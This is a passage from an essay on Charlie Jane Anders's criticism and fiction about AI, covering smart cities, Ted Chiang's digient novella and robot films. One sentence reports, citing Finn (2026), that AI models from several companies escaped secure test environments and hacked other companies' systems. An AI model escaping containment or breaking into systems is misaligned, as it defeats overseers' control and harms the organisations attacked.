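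Anders answered that programmers would try to "imbue" their computers with the city's character. Perhaps they would, but the self would then come from a design decision that programmers could also make for a hospital or a ship. They might also end up with software that only talks as though it were New Orleans.

### Against the city as a computer

The media scholar Shannon Mattern attacked the whole comparison in *A City Is Not a Computer*, published in Places Journal in 2017. She was writing about newer projects than Songdo. The startup investor Y Combinator had announced research into building cities from scratch and asked what a city should optimise for. The founder of Sidewalk Labs, a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had wondered what a city built "from the internet up" would look like.

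Mattern accepted that cities process information and always have. Ancient cities kept records on clay tablets, and the Uffizi in Florence began as a block of government offices. But she argued that much of a city's intelligence is of other kinds, found in dance, ritual and cooking, and in physical traces such as the wear on an old staircase. Understanding how a neighbourhood has changed over generations takes experience of the place, which she thought went beyond computation.

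If Mattern is right, Anders's planning system would have trouble acquiring the sense of history that was supposed to make it self-aware. It might have records of where every car had parked for twenty years without being able to explain why residents still hated the road that cut their neighbourhood in half. Mattern probably overstated how much of this knowledge computers cannot learn. People write down recipes, film dances and record their grandparents' stories about the road, and today's AI can learn from all of these, even if a film of a dance leaves out the dancer's physical know-how.

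Her political objection is harder to answer. She warned against models that hand ethical decisions to a machine, because somebody has to choose what the software is for. More parking can mean slower buses, for example, and a system that assigns police based on data may send them repeatedly to the same few streets. Anders listed policing alongside water and rubbish collection, as if it too were mainly a matter of efficiency. She did notice that Songdo's video screens could be used for surveillance, but she ended with an image that suited IBM and Cisco, inviting readers to imagine their city "opening its millions of electronic eyes" to greet them.

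### Ted Chiang and the long way round

Today's AI came from engineers training models on human writing, much of it from the Internet, rather than from the Internet itself becoming conscious. The engineers then used people's corrections and ratings to improve the models. Anders deserves some credit for suggesting that AI might need "experience dealing with the quirks of humans en masse". The richest record of those quirks turned out to be people's writing, because traffic data shows where a billion people went online but very little of what they were thinking.

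She came closer to this route in another io9 piece from the same summer, *Ted Chiang redefines how everybody will write about artificial intelligence*, a review of Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*. The surviving copy has no byline, but Anders linked to it as her own in 2026. The review opens by calling the belief that AI will "spring up on its own" wishful thinking.

In the novella a software company hires Ana, a former zookeeper, to train digital creatures called digients. The digients have a "reward map", so their owners can bribe them with digital food, and they learn slowly, much as children do. Meanwhile companies go under and the platform the digients were built on becomes obsolete. The book's blurb quotes two suggestions that Alan Turing made in 1950. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other, which Chiang explores in the novella, was to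 give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child.

Anders found this persuasive. She wrote that people had become used to imagining that AI would "just spontaneously generate" from game-playing or from "increasingly complex problem-solving algorithms", which is almost exactly how the city wakes up in her own essay. She may have held both ideas loosely, since she said in the review that she was no expert on AI. The ideas would be compatible if a city's residents were teaching it, but a driver looking for a parking space isn't trying to teach the city.

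The novella's theory was partly right, since today's models did learn from people, mainly through language, but they didn't need a childhood. In a passage that Anders quoted with approval, Ana concludes that common sense from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to teach, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Engineers avoided this by training models for months on records left by millions of people. Anders also inferred that the best AIs might have no commercial use, and that a perfect digital assistant might stay loyal to one person however hard its makers tried to sell copies to others, but companies now sell copies of the same assistant to any paying customer.

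Her remark that AI would be "quirky and impossible to tailor to our specific needs" has held up better. Current AI models are useful, but their makers still can't fully control them. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that escaped secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

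The critic Gary K. Wolfe gave more attention than Anders to the story's ethics. In *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, published by Locus in August 2010, he picked out the problem of creating sentient beings "whose entire universe is a market commodity". Anders touched on this when she asked what it means to erase a day or a year of a digient's memory by restoring an old backup. She was most moved, though, by the book's treatment of love, which, like the digients, demands time and attention.

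In Anders's novel *All the Birds in the Sky* (2016), a boy builds a computer in his bedroom, and it becomes self-aware partly because a girl keeps talking to it. Later it works through a network of handheld devices called Caddies, which Anders described to Gizmodo Australia as "iPhones on steroids in some ways".

### Robots on the screen and the page

In her other confirmed criticism of fiction about machines, Anders mostly considers whether the story works. Rotten Tomatoes lists her as io9's reviewer of several films with robots or computers. She thought *Tron: Legacy*, set largely inside a computer, felt as pointless as a machine built in a basement twenty years earlier just for "noodling on". She loved *Big Hero 6*, in which a boy befriends an inflatable medical robot, and called it one of the best science-fiction films in ages. She found the fourth *Transformers* film "dull, horrifying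 and miserable". She admired *The Terminal Man* (1974), about a man whose doctors put a computer in his brain to control his seizures, as a quiet, slow-moving masterpiece with one totally horrific scene.

Anders liked books about robots with inner lives. In a line quoted on StoryBundle, a site that sells collections of e-books, she recommends Madeline Ashby's novel *vN* as "strikingly fresh". Its heroine is a self-replicating humanoid robot raised by a family of humans and machines. Glenn (2022) explains in *HADRON AGE SF (47)* that the robot eats her grandmother at her kindergarten graduation.

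This record has no signed posts by Anders about some better-known titles. io9 ran a review of *Chappie* that praised the robot but criticized the film, and a post praising the television series *Person of Interest*, in which a hacker builds a powerful AI, but the surviving copies have no byline. No signed review by Anders of *Her*, *Ex Machina* or *Transcendence* has been found.

*What If the Robot Uprising Was an Anti-War Movement?* is by somebody else. Its author was promoting a short story of their own, "Drones Don't Kill People", and that story is Newitz's. The narrator is a military drone that could kill from the moment it became conscious, and the drones rebel by refusing to go on killing. It was an unusual premise for a site that marked the fictional date of Skynet's awakening with *Happy Birthday, Skynet!*, a list of links that put Pentagon robots next to a film called *Lady Terminator*.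 (Skynet is the military computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.)

### After io9

In 2018, Newitz and Anders discussed the fear of robots in *Episode 5* of their podcast. Anders still mixed news with fiction. She expected machines to take over many repetitive jobs within about ten years, and armed robots to decide when to kill civilians in city streets. She also discussed her favourite *Doctor Who* story, "The Robots of Death", whose robots unsettle people because they have no body language and move like the walking dead. Newitz emphasised slavery and revolt. Anders ended by saying that much of the fear is really "a fear of femininity" entering work and power. That hardly explains Skynet, though it fits *Metropolis* and the deadly female robots of 1970s television.

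By October 2026 Anders was less comfortable with the subject. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, she wrote that she had been struggling with the ethics of stories about self-aware computers. She still valued them as a way to explore consciousness and the abuse of labour, but worried that they helped convince the public that Silicon Valley was close to inventing "machines that can think for themselves". She likened them to stories about faster-than-light travel, which nobody expects soon. The comparison goes too far, because known physics appears to forbid such travel and nothing comparable rules out a conscious machine.

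Chiang told Anders that no writer can guarantee being understood. He suggested setting stories about machine minds in the distant future or an alternate past, or explaining the machine's workings so carefully that nobody could mistake it for a chatbot.

Her worry applies to her own 2010 essay, in which she cited IBM's conference invitation and a Cisco executive's enthusiasm and told readers that "we'll have to build cities that can think for themselves".
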